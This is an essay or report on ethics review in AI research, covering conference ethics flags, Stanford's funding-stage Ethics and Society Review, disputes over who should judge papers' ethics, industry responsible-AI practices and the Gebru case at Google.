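| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
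| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 76 of the 446 papers (17%), the authors made a relevant change to the research. Some removed identifying information, obtained consent or ethics board approval, or added safety tests. In the other 83%, the authors ignored the concern or dealt with it by rewriting the paper.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, while the others wrote about technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer most concerned about ethics gave the paper a 6 and the others gave it 4 or 5, so an author who wanted a better result next time would sensibly have focused on the other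 reviewers.

Of the 25 researchers invited to interviews, three agreed and 22 didn't reply. One said peer review was "mostly to filter out papers". Another accepted several of the criticisms as fair, but thought the main one was about presentation. That team cut the part reviewers disliked and recruited 5,000 people for another round of labelling. The third compared review to a coin flip, and had rewritten the introduction but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. These interviews suggest why authors revise as they do, but three people cannot represent everyone who wrote the 446 papers.

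The 17% is also a poor estimate of how much ethics review achieves overall, because it leaves out the 641 flagged ICLR papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Reviewers had the most influence over those papers, since authors had to satisfy reviewers to get their papers accepted.

It also leaves out projects that authors abandoned. The team could not trace 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. If authors had dropped just 100 of those because of the flag, 176 of 546 projects (32%) would have changed or stopped. The 100 is hypothetical, as there is no evidence of how many, if any, were dropped for that reason.

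Some flags were also surely wrong. If 35% of the ICLR flags were baseless, the same share that two ethics reviewers agreed were baseless at NeurIPS in 2021, only about 290 of the 446 papers had anything to fix. If all 76 changes were among those papers, the share with changes rises to 26%. Sometimes reviewers asked only for a change in wording, as in many of the ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read. An author who adds a missing paragraph on privacy has done what the reviewer wanted, but Nishi and colleagues count the research as unchanged.

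Other gaps would make the 17% too high. Authors revise rejected papers for many reasons, and a team may add a safety test because it had more time or because a technical reviewer wanted one. Nishi and colleagues have no comparison group of unflagged papers, so they can't tell how many of the 76 changes would have happened without a flag. If 10% of similar unflagged papers had improved in the same way, flags would account for only about seven of the 17 percentage points. This comparison would be fairly easy to make, because reviewers flag papers so inconsistently that ICLR's archive must contain many similar papers that weren't flagged.

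Even with these problems, the study is the best evidence so far on what happens after a flag. Nearly half of the authors made no change that four readers could find. That result would count as a success only if abandoned projects and mistaken flags were common.

### Review before the work begins

Most of these authors had finished their experiments before anyone raised an ethical concern. Suppose an ethics reviewer tells the group behind the court dataset that it should record which arrests led to a conviction. Before the project starts, the group can simply add a column to its spreadsheet, but once the paper is written, it has to go through ten years of records again and will be much more tempted to add a paragraph on the limits of arrest data instead.

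Offering early advice is not enough, because few people take it. Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a service that had answered authors' questions about ethics in security research. It closed, partly for lack of interest. The authors who most needed help might also never have realised they had a question to ask.

Stanford University dealt with this by holding back money. In 2020 it set up the Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe after its first year. A university institute that gives grants for AI research agreed not to release funds until applicants had been through the review. It works like this:

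1. Applicants submit a statement with their proposal, usually about a page long. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then give principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design follows them.
2. The institute judges the proposals on scientific merit and forwards the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two professors read each of these, one who knows the field and one from a different discipline, such as philosophy or anthropology. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. Applicants see the comments but not the rating.
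4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some at once and asks other applicants to respond, if necessary several times.
5. The panel makes a recommendation to the institute, which takes the final decision.

The organisers added the part about principles and design after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Applicants also kept writing about the safety of participants in their experiments, which an institutional review board already covers. The new review is supposed to cover what such boards leave out. *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, an article from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, gives as one example the effect of algorithms on fairness in sentencing, an issue closely related to the bail score.

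In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the small-grant teams to respond. It eventually supported every project, although at least one panel member would have liked to veto several. In 26 of the 35 small-grant proposals, the panel raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whose data the team would use, whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. Before building anything, the team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them on diverse groups of students, and involve experts in educational equity throughout. These commitments affect what the team builds.

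Another project aimed to develop a noninvasive way to measure stress at work. In their statement, the researchers acknowledged that oppressive employers or repressive governments might use it for surveillance, but they said only that they would take privacy and users' control seriously. The panel asked which specific design features would address the risk. After a meeting, the researchers promised to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. That might influence other laboratories, but it would count mainly as a change in wording by the standard that Nishi and colleagues used.

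Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. The journal version of *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for that figure, so the true share could easily be less than half.

"Influenced" can also mean very little. When interviewers asked 16 grantees for details, only four could name something concrete they had changed. One of them was considering making privacy the main research question instead of a side issue. Six others expected the review to shape their projects but were too early in their work to say how. Five saw no effect. The remaining grantee thought the review could have changed the project, but the panel's concerns were about data collection, which was already finished even though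 the review took place at the funding stage.

The Stanford figure of four out of 16, or 25%, shouldn't be compared directly with the 17% at ICLR, because it comes from the grantees' own accounts, while the ICLR figure comes from outsiders comparing papers. Most of the Stanford projects were also low-risk enough that the panel asked for nothing further. Bernstein and colleagues warn that they did not measure grantees' attitudes beforehand, and that a few people had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The grantees might also have wanted more money from the same institute. Most importantly, the evaluation ended before anyone could check whether the teams kept their promises.

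An engineer described a Stanford team that spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. Most NeurIPS authors in 2020 spent no more than two hours on their impact statements, but the Stanford team considered the risks while it could still change its plan.

By late 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that gives the grants. In one case, researchers building a tool to predict which new chemicals would be toxic realised, from an example in the instructions, that people could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and chose to return to the panel, which then developed a framework for misuse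 of AI in biomedicine. The organisers selected this example, so it may not be typical, but a conference reviewer seems unlikely to get the same result from a box on a form.

Stanford HAI still required the ethics review in 2025, when it offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 (*2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*, 2025). Applicants had three pages, not counting references, and one was for ethics.

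Reviewing the whole field this way would be difficult. Stanford took about five years to review 160 proposals, and NeurIPS alone now gets about 30,000 submissions a year. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, some of whom lead the Stanford review, say in *Looking Beyond the IRB* (2025) that the review takes a lot of professors' time, can delay grants and could become a checklist if it grew. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff or junior researchers could handle about half of the proposals, since many pose little risk.

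European funders review research ethics at a larger scale. In Horizon 2020, the European Union's former research programme, applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and the programme reviewed every proposal in line for funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* describes the steps: staff first sorted some of the proposals, two or more outside experts screened those that needed it, and only serious or complex cases got a full assessment. Waeiss and colleagues add that when a project funded by the European Research Council raises complex ethical issues, the researchers' promises become part of the grant contract. This addresses the biggest weakness in the Stanford evidence, because a funder can check whether a team has kept to its contract.

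Funders can't reach people they don't fund, however. The company that sells the bail score pays its own developer, and the inventor of the algorithm may have needed only a laptop and some free time. Projects also change after they start. A panel might approve a dataset meant for studying missed court dates and never hear that the group had started to predict reoffending. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that some researchers now treat advance approval as a hurdle and stop thinking about ethics once they have cleared it. They want a second review after the research is done.

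### Should a flag follow the paper?

Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences do some of this early work themselves by requiring authors to submit their plans for an ethics check before they submit a full paper. This would suit a team about to collect data on thousands of people but makes less sense for other researchers. AI researchers can go from an idea to a paper in three months, and they often don't know at the start whether the idea will work or which conference they will choose. Applying the rule to everyone would produce tens of thousands of plans, many for papers that nobody would write.

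Their main proposal would require fewer resources. Authors resubmitting a paper would confidentially tell the next conference about any earlier ethics flag, the kind of concern, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern from scratch. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair would not learn about the earlier review, its scores or where it took place.

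The case for this is that ethics flags are inconsistent. At NeurIPS in 2021, when one committee flagged a paper, there was an 87% chance that the other did not. If the odds are similar at the next conference, an author who ignores a flag will probably never hear about the problem again. Hantke and colleagues heard of a paper that one leading security conference rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted. Their interviewees rated the idea of a single ethics committee for all four conferences 4 out of 5 on average, but the interviewers had told them to ignore feasibility, and several doubted that the idea was feasible.

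The same inconsistency is also the best argument against carrying flags over. An author whose paper got a baseless flag would have to answer for it again at the next conference, and perhaps at the one after that. If flags are carried over, Nishi and colleagues' plan to keep them from the ordinary reviewers is essential. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, 2020) describes an experiment in which 133 novice reviewers assessed 19 papers. Reviewers who learned that a similar conference had already rejected a paper were biased against it, especially in their scores for quality. An ethics flag could easily do more damage than an ordinary rejection if reviewers learned of it.

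Honest authors would also bear most of the burden. Someone who reports a flag gets an extra review, while someone who hides it is treated the same as before unless a chair finds out. Other conferences could check ICLR's flags, which are public, but NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree, so their organisers would have to share records in confidence.

Conferences could avoid much of this trouble by carrying over a flag only when an ethics reviewer had confirmed a real issue. If they had required two ethics reviewers to agree, the 202 papers from 2021 with two ethics reviews would have produced about 79 lasting flags. The developer of the bail score would then not have to answer again for a flag raised only because a reviewer disliked the paper. But if two ethics reviewers had confirmed that the arrest data exaggerated the risk in one district, the developer would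 have to tell the next conference what had been done about it.

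## Who should judge the ethics of a paper?

An author who faces the same ethics flag at several conferences will want to know why the people who raised it get to judge. Pedro Domingos asked this on Twitter in December 2020, at the end of the first year of ethics review at NeurIPS. GeekWire reported that he was alarmed that the conference was rejecting papers on ethical grounds. He asked how anyone would guard against ideological bias in the reviews, and since when conferences were responsible for "policing the perceived ethics of technical papers".

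Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that critics like Domingos dismissed qualitative work because they lacked the skills for it. "Qualitative methods have rigor," she wrote, and she thought ethical assessment could be generalised and sustained. Leaders of the computer science school at the University of Washington, where Domingos is a retired professor, also published a statement saying that a potential for harm "does not necessarily negate the value" of research, but that nobody should be excused from considering it. They thought people should support trying different ways to counter harm.

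Oren Etzioni, another retired professor there, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, called it "absolutely essential" to consider the ethical impact of AI research. But he found it hard to dispute what Domingos said about online attacks and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas.

Only Chowdhury's reply really addresses who should judge. A researcher can agree with the university that everyone must consider harm and still not want a committee to check. Chowdhury argues that judging ethics takes skill, so a conference can find people who have it.

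Domingos did not reject every ethical rule. In his article on politics in AI, he complained that opponents had mistaken his argument for a denial that any ethical considerations are valid. In *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (Quillette, 2021), he wrote that the rule allowing NeurIPS to reject work whose primary purpose was harm was "less controversial". He objected to the clause that let NeurIPS reject "methods, applications, or data that create or reinforce unfair bias", which he considered an ideological litmus test.

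He had a point about that clause, because it did not specify which standard of fairness reviewers should apply. Equal error rates usually conflict with a label that means the same in every district, so a developer who satisfies a reviewer concerned with error rates has created "unfair bias" in the eyes of a reviewer concerned with the label.

### Competence

Most conference reviewers know machine learning well but have never studied ethics. *Case Study* (2020), a paper on applying moral philosophy to language technology, argues that "ethics" in that field has come to mean mainly work on bias, and that researchers don't use a rich body of philosophical knowledge. The ACM's code of ethics, which ACL has adopted, restricts computing professionals to work in areas where they are competent, so a reviewer who took it literally might refuse to comment on ethics at all.

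One response is to give reviewers a simple method. *How Good Is NLP?* (2021) suggests that researchers rate an act on its consequences, the duties it respects or breaks, and the character it shows, then combine the three ratings. They should favour acts that do fairly well on all three and reject any that is completely unacceptable on one. The bail score might do well on consequences if it makes fewer mistakes than judges do. It might fail on duties, because it can keep a man in jail for what other people with similar records did. The method would stop a reviewer from overlooking that objection, but she would still have to decide whether it makes the score unacceptable or only worse.

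Reviewers could also take a course. In *Practising responsibility*, Nissim, Patti and Savoldi (2025) describe one they have taught to language technology students for four years. It runs for six weeks, with a lecture and a practical session each week. In one exercise, a student types up what people say during class. The others then discuss whether the transcript is data, who owns it, and whether the typist's exclamation marks were neutral. In another, students check the ethics statements of published papers against ACL's list of questions, which is close to what a reviewer does.

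One student wrote that the course had turned abstract ethical thinking into "crucial practical advice". This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the students would judge papers better than anyone else. The course takes at least 28 hours, so training all 21,921 technical reviewers that NeurIPS listed in 2025 would have taken more than 600,000 hours in total.

There are too few ethics specialists to leave the judgment to them alone. NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers in 2025. At five papers each, with one reviewer per submission, they could have read 3,205 submissions, about 15% of that year's total. People without their training have to choose which papers they read.

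Specialists could instead join research teams and deal with problems before submission. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, three researchers at the University of Zurich measured how often such teams write about society. They collected 101,919 AI papers that appeared online between 2014 and 2024 and checked each author's earlier publications. They counted an author as a computer scientist if at least 90% of that earlier work was in computer science or engineering.

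The researchers then had about 1,000 sentences labelled by hand as "societal" or not, trained a classifier on them, and ran it on the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions. A sentence counted as societal if it concerned an ethical value, such as fairness or privacy, or a public issue, such as misinformation or health.

| | Computer scientists only | Teams with a social scientist or humanist |
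|---|---|---|
| Societal sentences in an average paper | 7.8% | 20.9% |
| Papers with a societal research question | 8% | 35% |
| Share of all societal sentences in 2014 | 49.0% | 25.7% |
| Share of all societal sentences in 2024 | 71.2% | 3.8% |

(Teams that included natural scientists or medical researchers make up the rest.)

Social scientists and humanists write much more about society per paper, but they write few of the papers. In a set of 900 papers by computer scientists alone and 20 by teams with a social scientist, all of equal length, the computer scientists would write 94% of the sentences about society at the average rates in the table. Part of the difference per paper comes from the choice of topic. When the Zurich team controlled for subfield, year, team size and paper length, the gap shrank from about 13 percentage points to 5.6.

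These numbers measure the amount of attention to society, not its quality. A paper could score points just by using political tweets as data, and the classifier did not record whether authors were worried about a problem or creating it. A paper that presented the bail score as a way to make courts fairer would rate very highly. Some of the computer scientists may also know a lot about society, since people in computational social science often publish mainly in computing.

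The study still makes it hard to defend leaving ethics to specialists. By 2024, teams without specialists wrote most of the field's societal content, so a conference can't assume that anyone with specialist training has looked at a paper before it is submitted. Computer scientists will have to do much of the work, as authors and reviewers. But technical reviewers need less skill to notice that a dataset contains identifiable defendants than to decide what the researchers owe them. Their lack of training is therefore a reason for them to ask for help, and for conferences to teach them when to ask.

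### Legitimacy

Even a skilled panel may lack the authority to judge for everyone. NeurIPS's 2020 workshop on the broader impacts of AI research held a panel on ethical oversight in peer review. Its four speakers, including Heather Douglas and Brent Hecht, who had led the 2018 proposal, came from three American universities and DeepMind in London. Hecht also worked at Microsoft. One panel doesn't show who reviews papers, but a researcher in Nairobi or Beijing might reasonably ask who chose these people to set standards for her.

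A paper about Chinese courts had raised this problem a year earlier. In *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict how many months in prison a defendant would get for each charge. They used 238,749 criminal cases from the published records of China's Supreme People's Court. EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, published the paper.

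The model did better than the models it was compared with but was not very accurate. Its prediction for a charge was within 20% of the real sentence 42.6% of the time. For a 30-month sentence, any prediction from 24 to 36 months would count as correct.

Chen and colleagues included a section on ethics, which few authors did in 2019. They warned that the model might learn past discrimination and that judges might rely on it too much. They recommended using it only as an anonymous check after a judge had decided on a sentence. They did not discuss the defendants' privacy. The model read only the prosecution's accusation, which a defence lawyer would probably have raised as the first concern, but they mentioned this only as a reason for some of the errors.

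In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) used Chen and colleagues' paper to ask who should decide whether such work is fit to publish, and on what basis. As a basis, they used questions that other researchers had proposed for documenting datasets. Chen and colleagues had not mentioned telling the defendants or getting an ethics review. They had removed first names but left surnames and places, which might identify people from small communities. If a court later overturned a conviction, the dataset would still show the person as guilty.

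Leins and colleagues found the paper ethically naive, and did not accept similar datasets at other conferences as an excuse. They were less sure who should have stopped it. EMNLP's 2019 call for papers had no rule that let reviewers reject it on ethical grounds. The 2020 call did, but it relied on the ACM's code, whose principles, such as "avoid harm", are deliberately abstract. Leins and colleagues doubted that ACL should be an ethical gatekeeper or had the resources to be one. They preferred to require documentation for new datasets, and perhaps a risk assessment for code and models.

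Chen and most of the team worked for a company in Beijing, and their critics worked in Melbourne. Countries differ over what researchers may do with court records. Leins and colleagues note that researchers in the United States and Australia have studied whether a defendant's race or the time of day affects judges' decisions. Such studies could expose discrimination, but in 2019 France made it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to analyse the decisions of individual judges in this way.

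Defenders of ethics review can reply that a conference, unlike a government, decides only what appears under its own name, and that nobody elects the technical reviewers either. Both points are true, but authors in Beijing and Melbourne mostly agree on what makes an experiment sound, and they agree much less on what a court may do with a prediction.

The questions that Leins and colleagues asked about the data fall somewhere in between. Researchers in both cities could agree on whether a surname and a village identify someone, and probably that authors should mention it. They may never agree on whether judges should use algorithms to decide how long people stay in prison. Leins and colleagues suggest that perhaps judges should not. A conference has a much stronger case for enforcing rules about identifying people than for deciding whether judges should use algorithms in sentencing.

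Reviewers' sympathies can affect even the narrower judgment. Leins and colleagues thought a second dataset, for predicting human rights violations, was more clearly aligned with "social good" than the first, although it also needed better documentation. A panel that shared their sympathies might accept the second dataset and hold back the first, even though both had similar gaps. Conferences can reduce this risk by publishing their questions in advance and asking them of everyone.

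### Academic freedom

A group of computer scientists took up the argument about freedom in *An Open Letter to the Communications of the ACM* (2020). They wanted scientific work judged on its scientific merit and debate free of "prior restraint as to topic or viewpoint". The group included Domingos, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson and Judea Pearl, known for his work on cause and effect. Fifty academics had signed the letter by the time it was sent in January 2021, according to *Reaffirm core principles of scientific inquiry*, a later petition based on it.

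The letter was mainly about boycotts, public shaming and attempts to get people fired, and it did not mention ethics review. But a conference that rejects a sound paper because of its topic would break the first principle and arguably the second. The signatories said the tactics they opposed were contrary to the ACM's code of ethics, which ACL had adopted to judge papers. The code supports both free inquiry and avoiding harm, so quoting it won't settle a conflict between them.

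The most serious danger is that rejecting papers on ethical grounds could distort the evidence. Domingos argued that correcting scores for fairness could lead parole boards to release more dangerous people. Suppose ten equally good studies test this, and five support him. If reviewers reject three of those five as harmful and publish all the others, readers will find two studies for his view and five against. A legislator who read the literature honestly would wrongly think that most of the evidence was against him, and so would the people who want fairer scores.

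Researchers may also avoid a topic even if no one rejects their papers. Domingos wrote that the quarrel had no formal consequences for his career, but he had already retired. A student looking for a first job has more to lose. During the quarrel, NeurIPS announced that it would not tolerate statements "contrary to the NeurIPS mission and its Code of Conduct". It was responding to accusations of bullying, not judging papers, but a nervous student might have confused the two.

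Ethics review has had little visible effect on papers. NeurIPS formally rejected at most five on ethical grounds in the first two years of ethics review, and rejected authors can still put their work online. In 2020, Domingos called NeurIPS an outlier for requiring impact statements, but several other conferences now have similar rules. That strengthens his argument, because an author who disagrees with one conference's standards has fewer other places to submit.

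### Faces and crime

A 2020 campaign against a paper shows how hard it can be to tell an ethical objection from a scientific one. That May, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that could supposedly predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal, "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". The university withdrew the announcement after criticism and later reissued it. The university said that Springer would publish the paper.

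In a letter dated 22 June, a group called the Coalition for Critical Technology asked Springer not to publish a paper on using biometric data to predict criminality, and to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics for such predictions. About 1,700 people signed, according to Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality*. The organisers told MIT Technology Review, in *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020), that they were less concerned with this one paper than with what publishers encourage. Chelsea Barabas, a PhD student at MIT, said that race science keeps coming back "because publishers publish it".

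Springer told VentureBeat that it had never accepted the paper (*Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*). The editor decided on 16 June, after peer review, to reject it, and told the authors on 22 June, the date of the letter. So the letter can't have caused the decision, although Free Malaysia Today's *Amid reckoning on police racism, algorithm bias in focus* (2020) credited the outcry with stopping the paper. The criticism in May might have influenced the decision. Springer kept the reviews confidential, so nobody outside can tell whether the reviewers objected to the ethics, the science or both.

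In Vice's *Over 1000 AI experts condemn racist algorithms that claim to predict crime*, Audrey Beard, one of the organisers, gave the campaigners' central argument that no system could predict "criminality" without racial bias, because "criminal justice data is inherently racist". That argument would also rule out the bail score and any other attempt to predict crime from police or court records. People who worry about academic freedom have good reason to look closely at a demand this broad.

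*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) offered a much narrower objection to a similar paper by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97% accuracy and had passed peer review at the *Journal of Big Data*. Hashemi and Hall's pictures of "criminals" were all scans of printed police photographs, while their pictures of "non-criminals" all came from five other collections, with different cameras and a different file format. The model could have got its high score by recognising scans.

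To show how easily this happens, Bowyer's team trained a simple classifier to tell police photographs from ordinary ones. It was right 95.9% of the time. They then tested it on 689 pictures from a third collection, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. The people in these pictures had almost certainly never been convicted of anything.

Bowyer and colleagues proposed that journals reject a paper if the pictures for each label come from a different source. A referee could check this in five minutes without discussing politics, so Domingos would have little reason to call the rule ideological. It would have excluded Hashemi and Hall's paper, but it would not flag the bail score, whose developer took everyone's data from the same kind of court records.

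But the rule can't replace ethical judgment altogether. Bowyer's team suggested that a more convincing experiment might compare identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record. They expected any such search to fail, and argued that committing a crime doesn't change a person's face. If someone ran the experiment and found a faint signal, though, the rule would allow the paper, and an editor would still have to consider what a police force might do with it.

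The researchers eventually withdrew the *Journal of Big Data* paper for yet another reason. According to the retraction notice, which did not mention the scans, they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using people's biometric data. That would have been a failure of research ethics even if the model had worked.

Stopping a paper also does less than campaigners may hope. In 2016 Wu and Zhang posted *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* online, claiming that computers could infer criminality from faces. The paper reached the public without any conference's approval. A published refutation can reach people wherever such a claim spreads. It can also warn other researchers against making the same mistake, which a confidential rejection cannot do.

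### Who else could decide?

| Judge | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Know the work and can change it early | Want to publish it |
| Technical reviewers | Can test the claims | Have little training in ethics |
| Ethics specialists | Know the arguments and past cases | Are few, and often disagree |
| Affected people | Know what the harm is like | Are hard to represent fairly |
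| Funders | Can act before the work starts | Reach only what they fund, and may have political aims |
| Legislators | Have authority over a technology's use | Are slow, and govern one country |

Authors are the first to judge a paper's ethics, whatever the rules say, because nobody else is there when they choose the data. However, they can overlook people their work affects. Chen and colleagues thought sensibly about how judges would use their model, but not about the defendants in their records, who had no part in the project.

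Those defendants might have objected to the surnames at once. Affected people also have the best claim to say how bad a mistake is, but they won't all agree. A man needlessly jailed for months and a woman burgled by someone out on bail would choose very different cut-offs for the bail score. A conference that consulted only one of them would be taking sides. Still, the Zurich study cites evidence that researchers and the public often rank the risks of AI differently, so leaving both out means relying on priorities that many people don't share.

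Funders have more power than conferences because they can withhold money before anyone does the work. Stanford used this power to make researchers think about harm, but a government can use it to punish research it dislikes. Scientific American described how the US administration had terminated grants, cut laboratories' funding and investigated more than 50 universities. The administration told Columbia University that its federal money depended on changes to its disciplinary policies and to an academic department. People who fear that ethics review will enforce a political view have much more reason to worry about governments using funding this way.

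Governments can also control publication directly. Leins and colleagues describe the case of Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who modified a bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets. The Dutch government made him apply for an export licence before he could publish in an American journal, and eventually granted it. Few AI papers pose such an immediate danger, and licensing every AI paper would overwhelm any ministry.

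Legislators are better placed than conferences to judge how a technology is used. Santa Cruz, California, was one of the first American cities to try software that predicts where crimes will happen. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that the city council voted unanimously to ban it out of concern about racial inequality. Unlike a conference, the council could stop the police from using the tool, but it did so nine years after the city first tried it.

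These groups could divide the work of judging a paper on the bail score. Technical reviewers can check whether the arrest data support the accuracy claims, and ethics reviewers can check whether the dataset exposes the people in it. Defendants and victims can say how each kind of mistake harms them. The legislature should decide whether courts may use the score at all. A conference that rejected a sound paper to prevent that use would be claiming an authority it doesn't have and depriving legislators of the error rates they need.

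## How do AI companies weigh ethics against research and product goals?

Unlike a conference, a company that builds AI can cancel a project at the start, change the data, hold back a finished model or turn a customer away. The company that sells the bail score could do nearly everything an ethics reviewer can only ask for. It could trace the arrests that ended without a charge, report error rates for each district, and write into the contract that no judge may rely on the score alone.

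A company developing a score earns nothing from it until it sells it, and the company also pays the salary of the developer who thinks the score isn't ready. An author who loses an argument with an ethics reviewer at NeurIPS can submit the paper somewhere else, but an employee who loses an argument with a manager may have to find another job, and usually has to leave the evidence behind because the company owns it.

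### What people in companies report

Companies call their work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar matters "responsible AI". In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of this work published between 2019 and August 2025. All the studies were based on interviews, surveys or other research with people who work in industry.

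Some practices have improved. In the early studies, developers found bias "by happenstance" or raised it in "water cooler conversations". Since 2023, many have described regular tests and dedicated jobs, and for some, good documentation counts towards their performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take ethics more seriously.

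Even so, more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Deng and colleagues describe how this happens. Staff who test a system for bias have to work within a timetable and budget set by the people building the product, so they often test only superficially. Managers assign engineers to the core model first. Leaders often resist tests that would cost money or delay a launch. People burn out or move to projects with more resources, and start-ups have even less time to spare than large companies.

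These findings come almost entirely from what people told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, three watched people at work and two were controlled experiments. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. People who agree to talk about responsible AI often work on it, and staff in most departments would say they need more time and colleagues. All nine reviewers had themselves published studies of this kind, and five work at Microsoft. But the complaints are specific, and they have stayed much the same for six years while awareness of ethics has grown.

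The people responsible for this work need training as well as more time and authority. Deng and colleagues also found more than 120 studies in which such people lacked the training to do it well. Some tried to make a model fair to women by deleting the column that recorded sex, although other columns can carry the same information. The developer of the bail score could make the same mistake by deleting each defendant's district. The number of past arrests would remain, and would still be higher for people the police watch more closely.

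### Why a company might skip a test

A company can sell a bad score even if nobody there wishes defendants harm. Suppose the bail score has a 30% chance of a serious fault. A month of testing would catch it but cost the company $200,000 in lost sales. If the company releases a faulty score, it will later lose $500,000 in refunds and legal fees, while defendants will lose $5 million in wages and homes, as well as months of freedom, which are harder to price.

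| Losses the company takes into account | Expected saving from the test | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.3 × $0.5m = $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Its own, if it must compensate defendants for a tenth of their losses | 0.3 × $1m = $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Everyone's | 0.3 × $5.5m = $1.65m | $200,000 |

A manager who considers only the company's finances will skip the test, even though it would save society as a whole about eight times its cost. A fairly weak compensation law is enough to change that decision.

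People in the studies named four ways to persuade managers, and each changes a different number in this calculation. Better tools make the test cheaper. If it took two weeks, it would cost about $100,000 and pay for itself. Appeals to reputation increase the losses the company expects from a scandal. Customers can refuse to buy an untested score, and regulators can fine the company or bar it from a market. Several of the studies report that regulation worked well as an argument, especially in companies that already had lawyers responsible for it.

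Deng and colleagues cite several researchers who warn about a drawback of appealing to profit: companies that adopt ethics for their reputation may do only the visible parts. An employee who has argued for months that testing saves money will also have few arguments left for a test that doesn't.

### A form for industry researchers

Most of these studies are about people who build products. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers who work for companies but also publish at conferences and in journals. These researchers can't easily claim that their work is far from practical use, because their employers may soon put their results into products.

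Four things influenced whether and how the researchers dealt with possible harm: their relationship with product teams, a company culture that prioritized innovation and speed, misconceptions about what societal impact is, and a shortage of tools and procedures. The team designed a Societal Impact Assessment template with the 25 researchers and 16 people experienced in this kind of assessment. Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company then tried it for a week, which revealed its strengths and limitations.

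A week with interns can show whether people understand a form and find it useful, but not whether it changes what a company builds, and interns have little power to delay a product. The form can also correct a misconception and give researchers a procedure, but it can't slow down a company that is in a hurry. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan accept that wider changes are necessary and wanted something researchers could use in the meantime.

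Companies could make such a form more effective by copying Stanford, which withholds grant money until applicants complete its ethics review. A research director could withhold computing time in the same way. That would give whoever reads the form some power over the timetable, which people in the 161 studies mostly lacked.

### Timnit Gebru's paper

Companies also control what their researchers publish. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender. The paper criticised large language models for the energy they use and for learning prejudice from collections of text too big for anyone to check. It also warned that readers mistake the models' fluent sentences for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

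Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She replied that she would remove her name if they told her who had reviewed the paper and what the reviewers had said, and agreed to discuss a better process. Otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed a group of women and allies at Google Brain, the research division, complaining about the company's record on diversity and urging them to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, the documents made no difference. In early December Google told her that it was accepting her resignation immediately, partly because of that email. Gebru said that Google had fired her.

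Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff that he later published. He wrote that reviewers needed two weeks but received the paper only a day before its deadline. He also said that the paper omitted recent research on making models more efficient and less biased, and so did not meet Google's standard for publication.

Colleagues disputed this, saying that Google often approved papers at short notice. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google Brain, wrote that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

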